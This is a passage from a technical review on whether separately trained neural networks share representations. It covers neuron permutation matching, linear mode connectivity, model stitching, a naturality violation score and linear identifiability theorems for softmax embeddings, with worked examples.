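The first method matches activations. It runs the same inputs through both networks, A and B. For each layer, it multiplies each unit's activations in A with each unit's activations in B to get a score for every pair, then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Choosing the highest-scoring pair first can miss this pairing. If A's first unit scores 0.9 and 0.8 with B's two units, and A's second scores 0.8 and 0.1, starting with the 0.9 gives a total of 1.0, while the other pairing gives 1.6. Fast algorithms for this assignment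 problem have existed for decades, and each layer's pairing can be found separately.

The second method needs no data and searches for the order of B's units that brings its weights as close as possible to A's. This is harder because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their method finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, then moves on to another layer, and repeats this until nothing changes. It always stops, usually within seconds or minutes, but not necessarily at the best order. The third method starts from the second one's solution and adjusts the order by training to lower the loss of the averaged network. It gave the best results but was by far the slowest.

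All three methods removed the barrier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for a 20-layer residual network with 32 times the usual width, but not for one of normal width. On ImageNet, the barrier shrank by 67 per cent. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would also do better on ImageNet.

The failures are hard to interpret because the search may have missed a better ordering of the neurons. Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width. They observe that narrow networks have similar training curves even though no known reordering connects them. They guess that permutations are only part of the answer, and that more general linear maps relate the layers of separately trained networks.

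Averaging two networks can also produce a barrier even when their units are paired correctly. Jordan et al. (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that the activations of averaged networks vary too little, which harms performance. This happens because matched units are imperfectly correlated. If two units each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.4, their average has a variance of only 0.7, and these reductions can build up in a deep network. Jordan et al. correct them by rescaling the signals inside the averaged network.

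### What width and training contribute

Wider networks are easier to match partly for a reason unrelated to learning. Suppose the incoming weights of the units in networks A and B are drawn at random from the same distribution. A unit in A may have no close counterpart in B if the networks have few units, but with enough units, almost every unit in A will have one. This fits a result that *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) attributes to Entezari and colleagues, who showed that suitably initialised two-layer networks are linearly connected before any training, up to a reordering of their units.

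For trained networks, the same reasoning requires that different seeds lead to roughly the same distribution of units. Sharing a distribution would be a real similarity, but a weaker one than learning the same fixed list of features. The barrier also does not always fall steadily as networks widen. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network, and found that the barrier after reordering falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent.

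In fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues could not find neuron orderings that connected two networks early in training, and the loss barrier between the networks fell gradually as training went on. They also constructed sets of weights that solve a task but that no reordering can connect. For unknown reasons, SGD does not seem to find such solutions, so connectivity depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

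Comparing more than two networks gives a stricter test. If networks B and C each match A exactly, they also match each other, but if they match A only approximately, they may not match each other as well, because the errors add up. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the earlier evidence supports only a separate reordering of neurons for each pair of networks, not one order per network that connects it to all the others at once. Barriers among three networks fell as width increased, so a common order may exist for very wide networks.

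These experiments used image classifiers. The matching code by Ainsworth and colleagues can handle attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different words, but reordering units is probably too limited a way to translate between transformers. In the basic design, each attention head computes a query vector $q$ for one word and a key vector $k$ for another, and uses only their dot product. Replacing $q$ with $Mq$ and $k$ with $(M^{-1})^\top k$ leaves every dot product unchanged for any invertible matrix $M$. Two transformers could therefore compute exactly the same function even if no reordering matches their query units. A fair test has to allow these transformations too, which makes it easier to pass.

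### Connected networks that do not match

A low barrier is good evidence of matching units only if networks without matching units have a high barrier. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found an exception when they averaged separately trained networks without reordering their units. As the networks got wider, the accuracy of the averaged network approached that of the originals. The loss barrier also fell nearly to zero once they rescaled the final outputs, which changes how confident the network is but not which answer it ranks first.

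The table gives the accuracy lost at the midpoint between two wide networks, in percentage points.

| Network and data | Width | No reordering | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The results in the table vary too much between runs to show that matching does harm. But matching clearly wasn't necessary, and accuracy also stayed high when the units were put in a random order before averaging.

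Ito and colleagues explain this by the small number of units that a very wide network uses. Most of its units have activations close to zero, and the active units in A are mostly at different positions from those in B. The averaged network then contains both networks side by side, each with its weights halved. To see the effect, write $W_A$ and $W_B$ for the weights of a layer and $z_A$ and $z_B$ for its inputs in the two networks. If the active units don't overlap, then $W_Az_B$ and $W_Bz_A$ are both close to zero, and the second layer of the averaged network computes

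$$\tfrac12(W_A+W_B)\cdot\tfrac12(z_A+z_B)\approx\tfrac14(W_Az_A+W_Bz_B)$$

Each further layer halves the signal again, but the final output still points in the same direction as $f_A+f_B$, the sum of the two networks' outputs, so the averaged network gives the same answers as a vote between the originals. In the experiments, the size of $W_Az_B$ relative to $W_Az_A$ did fall as width increased in every layer after the first.

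This is close to the worst possible case for isomorphism. If we translate B's units to the units at the same positions in A, naturality requires A's layer to treat B's activations as B's own layer does, but A's layer barely responds to them. The two networks might still match if their units were paired in some other order, but the flat loss along the line between their weights is no evidence of that. Even apart from the faulty proof, this undermines Chen and colleagues' proposal to use LMC as a sign of functionally equivalent features.

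It doesn't explain away the results of Ainsworth and colleagues, because in their experiments plain averaging failed badly but worked after reordering. Ito and colleagues used strong weight decay, with a coefficient of 0.003, which pushes more units towards zero. When the coefficient was 0.0001, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. So reordering can reveal a match only where averaging without it fails.

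An exactly solvable case also shows that connectivity can provide little information about individual units. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) studies networks without activation functions whose weight matrices are all invertible. In the two-layer case, the perfect solutions form two separate regions, depending on the sign of a determinant. Swapping any two units, whatever they respond to, flips the sign and moves the network into the other region, where a path, not necessarily straight, connects it to each solution.

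### Comparing activations along the line

LLFC is harder to satisfy because it concerns the activations at every layer as well as the final loss. Zhou and colleagues tested it on linearly connected pairs of networks, some produced by weight or activation matching and others by "spawning". In spawning, a network trains briefly, for instance for five epochs, and then splits into two copies that finish training on differently ordered data.

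For each test image and layer, Zhou and colleagues took the cosine between the averaged network's activations and the average of the two networks' activations. They repeated this a quarter and three quarters of the way along the line between the two networks' weights, as well as at the midpoint. The cosines were close to 1 in nearly all layers and varied little between images. They were much lower for separately trained networks whose neurons had not been reordered. A cosine ignores length, so the activations being compared could still differ by a positive factor, but they report that this factor was close to 1 in most cases.

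Measurements away from the midpoint matter because the unmatched networks of Ito and colleagues would pass at the midpoint. Their averaged network's activations also point in the direction of the average there, but are shrunk by a factor of 16 at the fifth layer. A quarter of the way along, however, the two networks contribute to the fifth layer in the ratio $0.25^5$ to $0.75^5$, or 1 to 243, while LLFC requires 1 to 3. The results of Zhou and colleagues therefore point to something closer to a real match than LMC does, at least for the image classifiers they studied. For the reordered residual networks, they too had to use 32 times the normal width.

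They trace LLFC to two conditions. The first is that the ReLU acts almost like a linear function between the two networks, which happens if matched units mostly have the same sign on the same inputs. The second, which they call commutativity, is the equation $(W_A-W_B)(H_A-H_B)=0$ from the previous section, where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the activations that enter the layer, after any reordering. Weight matching makes the first factor small and activation matching makes the second small, which explains why both methods work. In the experiments, commutativity held closely even though the weights and activations often differed considerably.

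Commutativity is related to naturality but weaker. It can be written as $(W_A-W_B)H_A=(W_A-W_B)H_B$, which means that the two layers' outputs differ by the same amount on A's activations as on B's. Naturality, with the reordering as the translation, requires their outputs on B's activations to be identical. For pairs that satisfy LLFC, Zhou and colleagues could feed one network's activations into the other's later layers without training any map between them, and the combined network still worked, which bears directly on whether naturality holds.

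### Joining two networks with a trained map

Most pairs of networks of normal width need a map between their activations, which stitching supplies. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* uses an affine map from network A's activations to the input of network B's next layer. Training adjusts only this map, so that the combined network's outputs match B's. For convolutional layers, the map applies the same matrix to the filters' outputs at each image position separately. With 64 filters in each layer, the matrix has 4,096 weights, regardless of image size.

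The paper stitched networks that differed only in their seed. They were the small convolutional network from Kornblith and colleagues' experiments and a 20-layer residual network, both trained on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1, a larger network trained to recognise 40 attributes of faces. The stitched residual network nearly always reached B's accuracy. Its worst result was 80 per cent of that accuracy, when stitched after the first convolutional layer. Wider networks lost less accuracy, but the loss was small even at normal width. An affine map can thus connect networks that reordering and averaging can't, as Ainsworth and colleagues guessed.

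The paper also tested sparse maps, in which each unit in B depends on only a few units in A. Maps fitted directly to B's activations lost much of their accuracy once about 80 to 90 per cent of their entries were zero, whereas a one-to-one pairing of 64 units would have more than 98 per cent zeros. The paper concludes that the layers usually cannot be matched by pairing their units. This agrees with *Convergent Learning*, which found shared subspaces but not always shared units.

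### What a successful stitch leaves open

A trained map can succeed even if the two layers carry largely different information. Suppose both layers encode whether an image shows a dog or a car, but A's layer also encodes the background colour, while B's also encodes the object's size. If B's later layers use only whether the image shows a dog or a car, a map that passes this on and sets everything else to a constant gives perfect accuracy. Stitching would then show that A's layer contains the information B uses for this task, but not that the layers match. With ten classes, such a map can pass on as few as nine directions.

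The map may also produce unusual activations that happen to make B's later layers give the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues suspected this for layers at different depths, and the paper on representation matching provides evidence that it can also happen between corresponding layers. The map in that paper began as the least-squares fit to B's activations and was then trained to improve the combined network's answers. As the answers improved, the translated activations moved away from B's, and CKA between the two fell.

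Another of its experiments stitched a network to itself. The map started as the identity, so the combined network was the original. The experiment then trained the map to lower CKA between its input and output while keeping the network's answers correct. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy. In ordinary stitching between two residual networks, CKA between translated and original activations averaged 0.92.

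As in Davari and colleagues' experiments, CKA fell while the network worked as well as before. The result also suggests that a successful stitch doesn't prove a match, since the later layers gave the same answers from noticeably different activations. CKA can also miss a loss of performance. The paper cites work on networks that learn several tasks in sequence, where CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically.

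One alternative is to fit the map by least squares, using only the two sets of activations and not the task's answers, so that it can't exploit the later layers' weaknesses. Least-squares maps performed well at almost every layer of the small convolutional network and in the middle of the residual network, but accuracy collapsed at several other layers. These failures don't prove that the layers are different, because least squares considers only the size of an error, and a small error in a direction that the next layer relies on can do more damage than a large one elsewhere. When a least-squares map does succeed, it is much better evidence that the layers match than a map trained on the task, because it reproduces the activations and preserves the network's answers.

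Another reply is to restrict the map to operations that the architecture allows, as Godfrey and colleagues did with reordering and positive rescaling. Such a map can't discard information, so the example with backgrounds and sizes can't arise. However, accuracy drops at most layers, and it is unclear how much of that drop reflects a real mismatch.

It is also uncertain whether each pair of layers has a single best map. The paper on representation matching trained several maps for the same two networks from different random starts and kept those that reached at least 80 per cent of B's accuracy. At most layers, the average of two such maps worked about as well as either one. At the first three layers it often didn't, even though each map worked well on its own. Good performance on the task therefore doesn't determine a single map at those layers, and a claim that two layers are "the same up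 to this map" depends partly on which map training found.

### Measuring how far a square fails to commute

None of these methods measures naturality itself. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) introduced a score that measures whether a square commutes. The horizontal arrows in its squares are changes from one stimulus to another, such as replacing a photograph of a car with one of a dog, whereas those in Chen and colleagues' squares are a network's layers. The test compares a brain with an image classifier by checking whether translating between them preserves the effect of the change.

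To describe changes in a common form, Kamitani uses a third system, the proxy space. This is an existing model that turns each image, or its caption, into a list of numbers. The change from one image to another is the difference $\Delta$ between their lists. Four linear maps, all fitted on the same training images, connect the three systems. $\Phi_B$ and $\Phi_M$ predict brain activity and network activations from the proxy space, $\eta$ translates brain activity into network activations, and $\eta'$ translates back. If the square commutes, going to the network by way of the brain gives the same result as going there directly:

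$$\eta(\Phi_B(\Delta))=\Phi_M(\Delta)$$

The Naturality Violation Score (NVS) is the average distance between the two sides, divided by the average distance after shuffling which brain change goes with which network change. Kamitani calculates this ratio in both directions and averages the two results. A score of 0 means the squares commute, and 1 is the level expected from shuffled pairs.

The score can also be limited to one kind of change by keeping only the part of $\Delta$ along a chosen axis. Kamitani tested this in a simulation with five independent factors: horizontal position, vertical position, scale, angle and colour. A simulated brain encoded all five, while one model kept only the two positions and another kept only the other three. CCA between the brain and each model was 0.99. But NVS for the first model was about 0.02 for the positions and 0.57 for the other factors, and the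 second model showed the reverse. When the score covered all changes at once, the two models got 0.32 and 0.23.

CCA is easy to outperform here because Kamitani used only the single best pair of directions, and one shared factor is enough to make that correlation high. Averaged over the brain's five directions, the correlation would be about 0.4 for one model and 0.6 for the other. RSA also separated the models, with scores of 0.57 and 0.72. NVS's advantage is that it identifies which factors each model has lost.

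A third model in the simulation, which was random and kept none of the factors, also scored about 0.57, although chance is supposed to be 1. The way the maps are fitted probably explains this. The simulated brain is a linear function of the five factors, so predicting the model from the brain amounts to predicting it from the factors. $\Phi_B$ followed by $\eta$ is then almost the same map as $\Phi_M$, even if the model is noise and both maps fit only chance patterns in the data. That direction scores near 0 and the other near 1, so the mean is near 0.5. In this simulation, a score of 0.57 therefore indicates that the model and the brain share nothing.

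### Brains and vision networks

Kamitani then applied NVS to brain scans of five people who had looked at photographs of objects. The study compared five visual areas with eight layers in each of three image classifiers, using three proxy spaces. It fitted the maps on 1,200 images and tested them on all 2,450 ordered pairs of 50 new images.

Animacy, the difference between living and non-living things, had the lowest average score of the six main axes, at 0.39, and the lowest score in each of the five people. The other axes, which included brightness, texture and real-world size, averaged between 0.52 and 0.72. Axes related to meaning matched best between higher visual areas and deep layers, while simple visual axes matched best between early visual areas and shallower layers. Kamitani fixed the method using the first person's data, and the pattern held in the other four.

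Animacy's lead over the other axes depends on which proxy spaces are used. A proxy is useful for an axis only if it contains information about that axis, and Kamitani checked this on held-out images. One of the three proxies failed the check for four of the six axes and another failed for two, but the averages include these cases. With the only proxy that passed for all six axes, animacy scored 0.37 and texture 0.40, so most of the gap disappears.

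In a control experiment, Kamitani found each axis separately in the brain and in the network, without a shared proxy, and the scores stayed close to chance. For one person and one network, the translated brain direction and the network's own direction typically had a cosine below 0.15. Kamitani takes this to show that the comparison needs a shared proxy. It could also mean that the proxy creates part of the agreement, although directions estimated from noisy brain data would have low cosines in any case.

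The study is limited to five people, one set of images and linear maps, and a different proxy space would test different changes. About a third of the variation in NVS reflects how well the maps and axes could be fitted. The most important limit for explaining why networks resemble each other is that the study compares networks with brains, not with other networks.

### A direct test between two networks

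A test of approximate naturality between networks would use the layers themselves as arrows and wouldn't need a proxy space. With the earlier notation, where $\tau_l$ translates layer $l$ of B into layer $l$ of A and $f_{l+1}$ is A's next layer, we could define the error at each layer as

$$N_l=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_{l+1}(\tau_l(b_l(x)))-\tau_{l+1}(b_{l+1}(x))\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_{l+1}(\tau_l(b_l(x)))-\tau_{l+1}(b_{l+1}(x'))\rVert^2}$$

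where $x'$ is an input drawn at random, independently of $x$. As with NVS, 0 is perfect and 1 is chance.

The small networks from the previous section show how this error differs from CKA. A and B are isomorphic, so with the right translation their error is 0, even though their CKA is 0.78. A and D have a CKA of 1, but their error is 0.5 when the translations are fixed as the identity. A outputs $3h_1+h_2$ and D outputs $h_1+h_2$, so on the inputs (2,2), (2,0), (0,2) and (0,0), A's last layer gives 8, 6, 2 and 0, and D's gives 4, 2, 2 and 0. The mean squared difference is 8 between outputs for the same input and 16 over all 16 ways of pairing an output of A with an output of D. The error is the first number divided by the second.

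For trained networks, the meaning of the result would depend on which translations are allowed. In a ReLU network, they should only reorder neurons and rescale them by positive factors, and they should be the identity at the input and output. They should be fitted to the activations on one set of images and tested on another. Repeating the test with unrestricted affine maps would show how much the extra freedom reduces the error. Two untrained networks would be a second baseline, alongside the shuffled inputs. The test would also need a check for outliers, which could dominate both averages, as they can with CKA. If separately trained networks are approximately isomorphic, their error should be well below that of untrained networks at every layer and should fall as the networks get wider.

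The experiments by Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing naturality. They compared two trained networks layer by layer, using reorderings of neurons to translate between them, but tested only the weaker condition of commutativity. Naturality requires $(W_A-W_B)H_B$ to be small, and this quantity could be calculated from the same networks and reorderings.

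## The view that the training objective fixes the representation

One proposed reason why separately trained networks might have approximately the same representations is that the training objective largely determines them. If every network that makes the best possible predictions must have the same representation, up to some stated class of transformations, then well-trained networks will match whatever their random seeds.

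Statisticians call a model identifiable if its output distribution determines its parameters. Permutation symmetry rules this out for neural networks, so researchers instead ask whether the output distribution determines the representation. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) distinguishes strong identifiability, where only the order, scale and offset of the units can vary, from weak identifiability, where a linear map can also mix the units. The best-known theorem for trained networks is a weak identifiability result.

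### Embeddings and label vectors

The theorem applies to networks whose final step has a particular form. The network turns an input $x$ into a list of $M$ numbers, $f(x)$, called its embedding. This is the representation in the last layer before the output. Each label $y$ also has a list of $M$ numbers, $g(y)$, which we can call its label vector. The network scores each label by the dot product of the two lists, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

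$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

In an image classifier, the label vectors are the weights of the final layer. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and each has its own vector. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) show in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that this family includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT, as well as some image models that learn without human labels.

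For example, a model P might have three labels and two-dimensional embeddings, with label vectors (0,0) for car, (1,0) for dog and (0,1) for cat. The scores for an image with embedding $(f_1,f_2)$ are then 0, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The dog probability divided by the car probability is $e^{f_1}$, and the cat probability divided by the car probability is $e^{f_2}$. If P gives an image probabilities of 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for car, its embedding must be $(\ln 6,\ln 3)$, or about (1.79, 1.10). We can compute the embedding from the probabilities without looking inside the network.

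Suppose model Q gives the same probabilities as P but has label vectors (0,0), (2,0) and (1,1). Its embedding $(f'_1,f'_2)$ must satisfy $2f'_1=f_1$ and $f'_1+f'_2=f_2$, so for this image it is about (0.90, 0.20). The same two equations hold for every other image, so Q's embedding is a fixed linear function of P's, even if the networks have different architectures and reached their answers by different steps.

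### The linear identifiability theorem

The general proof follows the example. Pick a reference label $y_0$. Dividing the probability of any other label by the probability of $y_0$ cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)^\top f(x)$$

If a second model, with embedding $f'$ and label vectors $g'$, has the same output distribution, the left side is the same for both models, so the right sides must be equal too. Now choose $M$ labels besides $y_0$ and put the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ side by side as the columns of a square matrix $L$. Do the same for the second model to get $L'$. The $M$ equations become $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$, and if $L$ is invertible,

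$$f(x)=A\,f'(x),\qquad A=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top$$

The matrix $A$ contains only label vectors, so it is the same for every input. A matching linear map relates the label vectors, so the dot products stay the same.

The theorem applies if the two models have equal distributions and one of them meets the diversity condition. This condition requires the differences between label vectors to span all $M$ dimensions, so we can choose an invertible $L$. It also requires the embeddings to span all $M$ dimensions, which makes $A$ invertible.

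Diversity requires at least $M+1$ labels. Language models usually have enough. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and embeddings with roughly a thousand dimensions. Many image classifiers have too few labels. With ten classes, the label differences span at most nine dimensions, so a classifier with 512 units in its last layer has at least 503 directions that don't affect its predictions. The same algebra still determines, up to a linear map, the part of the embedding that affects predictions. This would fit Kornblith and colleagues' finding that two CIFAR-10 networks shared about ten dimensions in the last layer before the output.

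### What it explains

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct label. With unlimited data, its average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Two models that reach this minimum have the same output distribution, and if they meet the diversity condition, their embeddings must agree up to an invertible linear map. This holds regardless of the seed, the architecture below the last layer and the order of the training data.

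This explains more than a similarity score or a set of translations does, because it gives a reason for the match. It also fixes the class of translations in advance and predicts where the match should fail, for instance when there are too few labels. But the objective only pushes both models towards the same probabilities. The linear relation comes from the dot product in the final step. If a flexible nonlinear function computed the scores from the embedding instead, equal probabilities would no longer imply a linear relation.

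The theorem also doesn't explain a high CKA. It predicts a CCA of 1 because CCA ignores invertible linear maps. But $A$ could stretch one direction a hundredfold, which would make CKA low. If separately trained models have a high CKA in their last layer, something besides their output distribution must limit the stretching.

The theorem also doesn't cover the layers below the last. The proof uses the dot product between $f(x)$ and the label vectors, and earlier layers have no such direct connection to the output. For example, an earlier layer in one network could contain a number $u$ that the next layer passes on, while the same layer in another network contains $u^3$ and the next layer takes the cube root. The networks would have identical embeddings, but no linear map would relate their earlier layers.

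Roeder and colleagues tested how close trained models come to this ideal. In a small simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, the mean CCA between two networks reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 to pick out the bottom half of an image given the top half. The embeddings became more linearly similar with longer training, more data, and wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

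They then compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers. We would expect this order from the theorem, but the experiment doesn't test the theorem directly. The four models have embeddings of different widths, and two models that satisfy the diversity condition with different widths can't have the same output distribution, because their tables of log-probability ratios have different ranks. So the experiment shows a tendency towards linear similarity among models whose predictions differ.

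### Nearly equal predictions

No two separately trained models have exactly the same output distribution, so the theorem can explain their similarity only if nearly equal distributions imply nearly linear relations between embeddings. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that whether this implication holds depends on how we measure the distance between distributions.

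They start with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,p')=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

KL divergence is the natural measure of how close two models are, because the cross-entropy loss exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even when no linear map brings their embeddings close together.

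Their construction is easiest to see with four labels and two dimensions. In model R, the label vectors all have length $\rho$ and point east for dog, north for cat, west for car and south for truck. Each image's embedding has length 1 and points in the direction of its correct label. Model S is the same except that cat and car are swapped in both the label vectors and the embeddings. No linear map turns R's embeddings into S's. Dogs and cars lie in opposite directions in R, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in S they are at right angles. The mean CCA between the two sets of embeddings is 0.5, the lowest possible value for four equally frequent points in two dimensions.

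For an image of a dog, R's scores are $\rho$ for dog, 0 for cat and truck, and $-\rho$ for car. S swaps the scores for cat and car. At $\rho=3$, both models give dog a probability of 0.91, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. At $\rho=10$, both give dog more than 0.9999, and the divergence is 0.0005. Making the label vectors longer brings the divergence as close to zero as we like, but it doesn't change the embeddings, so the CCA is still 0.5.

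The two models' probabilities for the unlikely labels still differ by large factors. At $\rho=10$, R gives cat a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and car about 1 in 485 million, while S swaps the two values. The proof of the identifiability theorem relies on the logarithms of such probabilities, but KL divergence weights each logarithm by the corresponding probability, so the logarithms of very small probabilities barely affect it.

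Nielsen and colleagues also simulated models of this kind. As $\rho$ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

A corollary is that if every input in a dataset has a single correct label, two models can both have a cross-entropy loss as close to zero as we like and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related. Such a dataset also has no best model for the theorem to describe, because the loss reaches zero only if the correct label has a probability of exactly 1, which softmax can't produce from finite scores. The same problem arises with text as well as image labels, since most long passages in a corpus probably occur only once and so have a single next token.

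### A distance that does limit the difference

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between output distributions, the log-likelihood variance distance. For one label, we list its log-probability on each input under each model. We divide each model's list by its spread, the standard deviation across inputs of the label's log-probability relative to a reference label. Then we subtract one list from the other and take the standard deviation of the result, which is zero if the two lists differ only by a constant. We repeat this for the other labels, and then with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged. The distance is the largest value found. It also includes two terms with a very small weight that compare the spreads, because without them it would not be a proper metric.

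This distance gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. Lengthening the label vectors no longer hides the disagreement, because the spread grows along with the scores. In the simulation above, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

If the distance between two models is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\epsilon$. This dissimilarity combines each model's embeddings with its label differences, scales every coordinate to the same variance and measures how much covariance the two models share. It does the same for the label vectors and keeps the larger result. The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. This threshold is 0.25 for two-dimensional embeddings but 0.00065 for the 768-dimensional embeddings of the smallest GPT-2, and separately trained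 language models are unlikely to be that close.

Nielsen and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 several times with two-dimensional embeddings. Images of each class formed a cluster. Some clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run, but others changed places. In one run, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. These two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA between them was only 0.55. The log-likelihood variance distance was about 1.55, far too large for the bound to apply.

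Nielsen and colleagues compare this pair with their construction, and the rearranged clusters do resemble it. But the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.13, which isn't small, since the divergence between a model that is certain of one class and one that guesses uniformly among ten is only 2.30. So the pair shows that models with equal losses can have quite different embeddings, but it doesn't show this for models with nearly equal predictions.

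Two dimensions are also unusually restrictive. Ten clusters can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 ways, counting rotations and reflections as the same, and most of these arrangements are not linearly related. In nine or more dimensions, an affine map can usually carry ten class centres to any rearrangement of them, so swapping clusters would do little to lower the CCA of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Nielsen and colleagues have a separate construction for $M+1$ labels, but their experiment doesn't test whether training produces anything like it. Rearranging clusters could still matter in a language model, which has far more tokens than dimensions.

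Their other experiment varied the width of the network. The inputs were points in a plane, and each point's label depended on its angle from the centre. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with an accuracy above 90 per cent. For the task with six classes, 16 of the 20 networks passed at the smallest width and all 20 at the largest. Wider networks had more similar output distributions, as measured by the new distance, and more similar representations. Both similarities also varied less from pair to pair in wider networks.

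Networks with closer output distributions also seemed to have more similar representations, even where the distance between the distributions was too large for the bound to guarantee any similarity. This gives some support to the view that output distributions determine representations, but it doesn't establish that one affects the other, because width could independently make both more similar.

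### Changing the objective

A more direct test is to change the objective and see whether the similarity changes as the theory predicts. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, do this with distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher. They use a simpler distance based on the scores before the softmax, called logits. After centering each model's logits so that they sum to zero for every input, the logit distance $d$ is the square root of the average squared difference between them. They prove that

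$$\text{mean CCA}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d^2}{M\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the $M$ directions in which they vary. For models R and S, $d^2$ is $2\rho^2$ and $\mu$ is $\rho^2$, so the bound is 0 at any $\rho$. Longer label vectors therefore don't produce a false guarantee of similarity.

KL divergence also bounds $d^2$ if no label ever has a probability below some $\tau$. The bound is $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the divergence, but $\tau$ is usually so small that the bound is useless. For R and S at $\rho=10$, it allows a squared logit distance of about 350 million, while the true value is 200. The paper also concludes that this bound doesn't help in practice.

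In the distillation experiments, some students minimized the KL divergence from the teacher and others minimized the squared logit distance. The table gives averages over five teachers with five students each.

| Data | Student's objective | Accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 7 classes | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| | Logit distance | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
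| | Logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 |
| Bird images, 33 classes | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 |
| | Logit distance | 92% | 0.99 |

The bird images also had labelled attributes, such as the colour of the crest, and the teachers learned to encode both the attributes and the class. A linear classifier recovered the attribute from the teacher's embedding 92 per cent of the time. This fell to 72 per cent for students trained on logits and to 6 per cent for students trained on KL divergence, close to the 3 per cent expected by chance. The two kinds of student predicted the class about equally well.

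This is good evidence that the objective can affect how similar embeddings are when accuracy hardly changes. It's less clear that the theorem explains the effect. On the synthetic points and the bird images, the students trained on logits reached a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize that divergence. The second group's embeddings may therefore have been less similar partly because training worked less well. Copying a teacher's scores also differs from learning from the data alone, since the teacher's scores for unlikely labels give the student much more information about the teacher's embedding.

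Ordinary networks are trained with cross-entropy, which gives only the weak guarantee of similarity that comes from KL divergence, yet their embeddings are often linearly similar. Nielsen and colleagues take this as a sign that something else contributes, such as how networks learn early in training. The objective alone does not seem to explain the similarity, even in the last layer.

### Layers below the last

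Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the argument to earlier layers by adding an assumption about the rest of the network. Suppose two networks have the same outputs, and in each network the part above a given layer is locally bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches or shrinks the distance between nearby points by at most a factor of $1+L$. We can then translate the first network's layer into the second's by mapping it to the shared output, then back down to the second network's layer. Each step changes these distances by at most a factor of $1+L$, so the translation changes them by at most a factor of $(1+L)^2$.

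If $L$ is zero, the translation preserves distances and must be a rigid motion, meaning a combination of rotation, reflection and shifting. If $L$ is small, the two layers match up to a rigid motion and an error of at most

$$\epsilon=c\sqrt{2L+L^2}$$

where $c$ does not depend on $L$. The error shrinks rather slowly, since an $L$ of 0.1 gives $0.46c$ and an $L$ of 0.01 still gives $0.14c$.

Unlike linear identifiability, this result explains a high CKA as well as a high CCA if the error is small, because rigid motions leave CKA unchanged. But it requires an assumption that many networks probably violate. Networks A and B from the earlier example gave the same output for every input, but their hidden layers had a CKA of 0.78. The theorem doesn't apply to them because their last step turns two units into a single number, so some different activations produce the same output. A classifier that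 discards the background of an image also maps different activations to the same output, on a larger scale. The assumption is more plausible for autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, because their later layers have to preserve most of the information.

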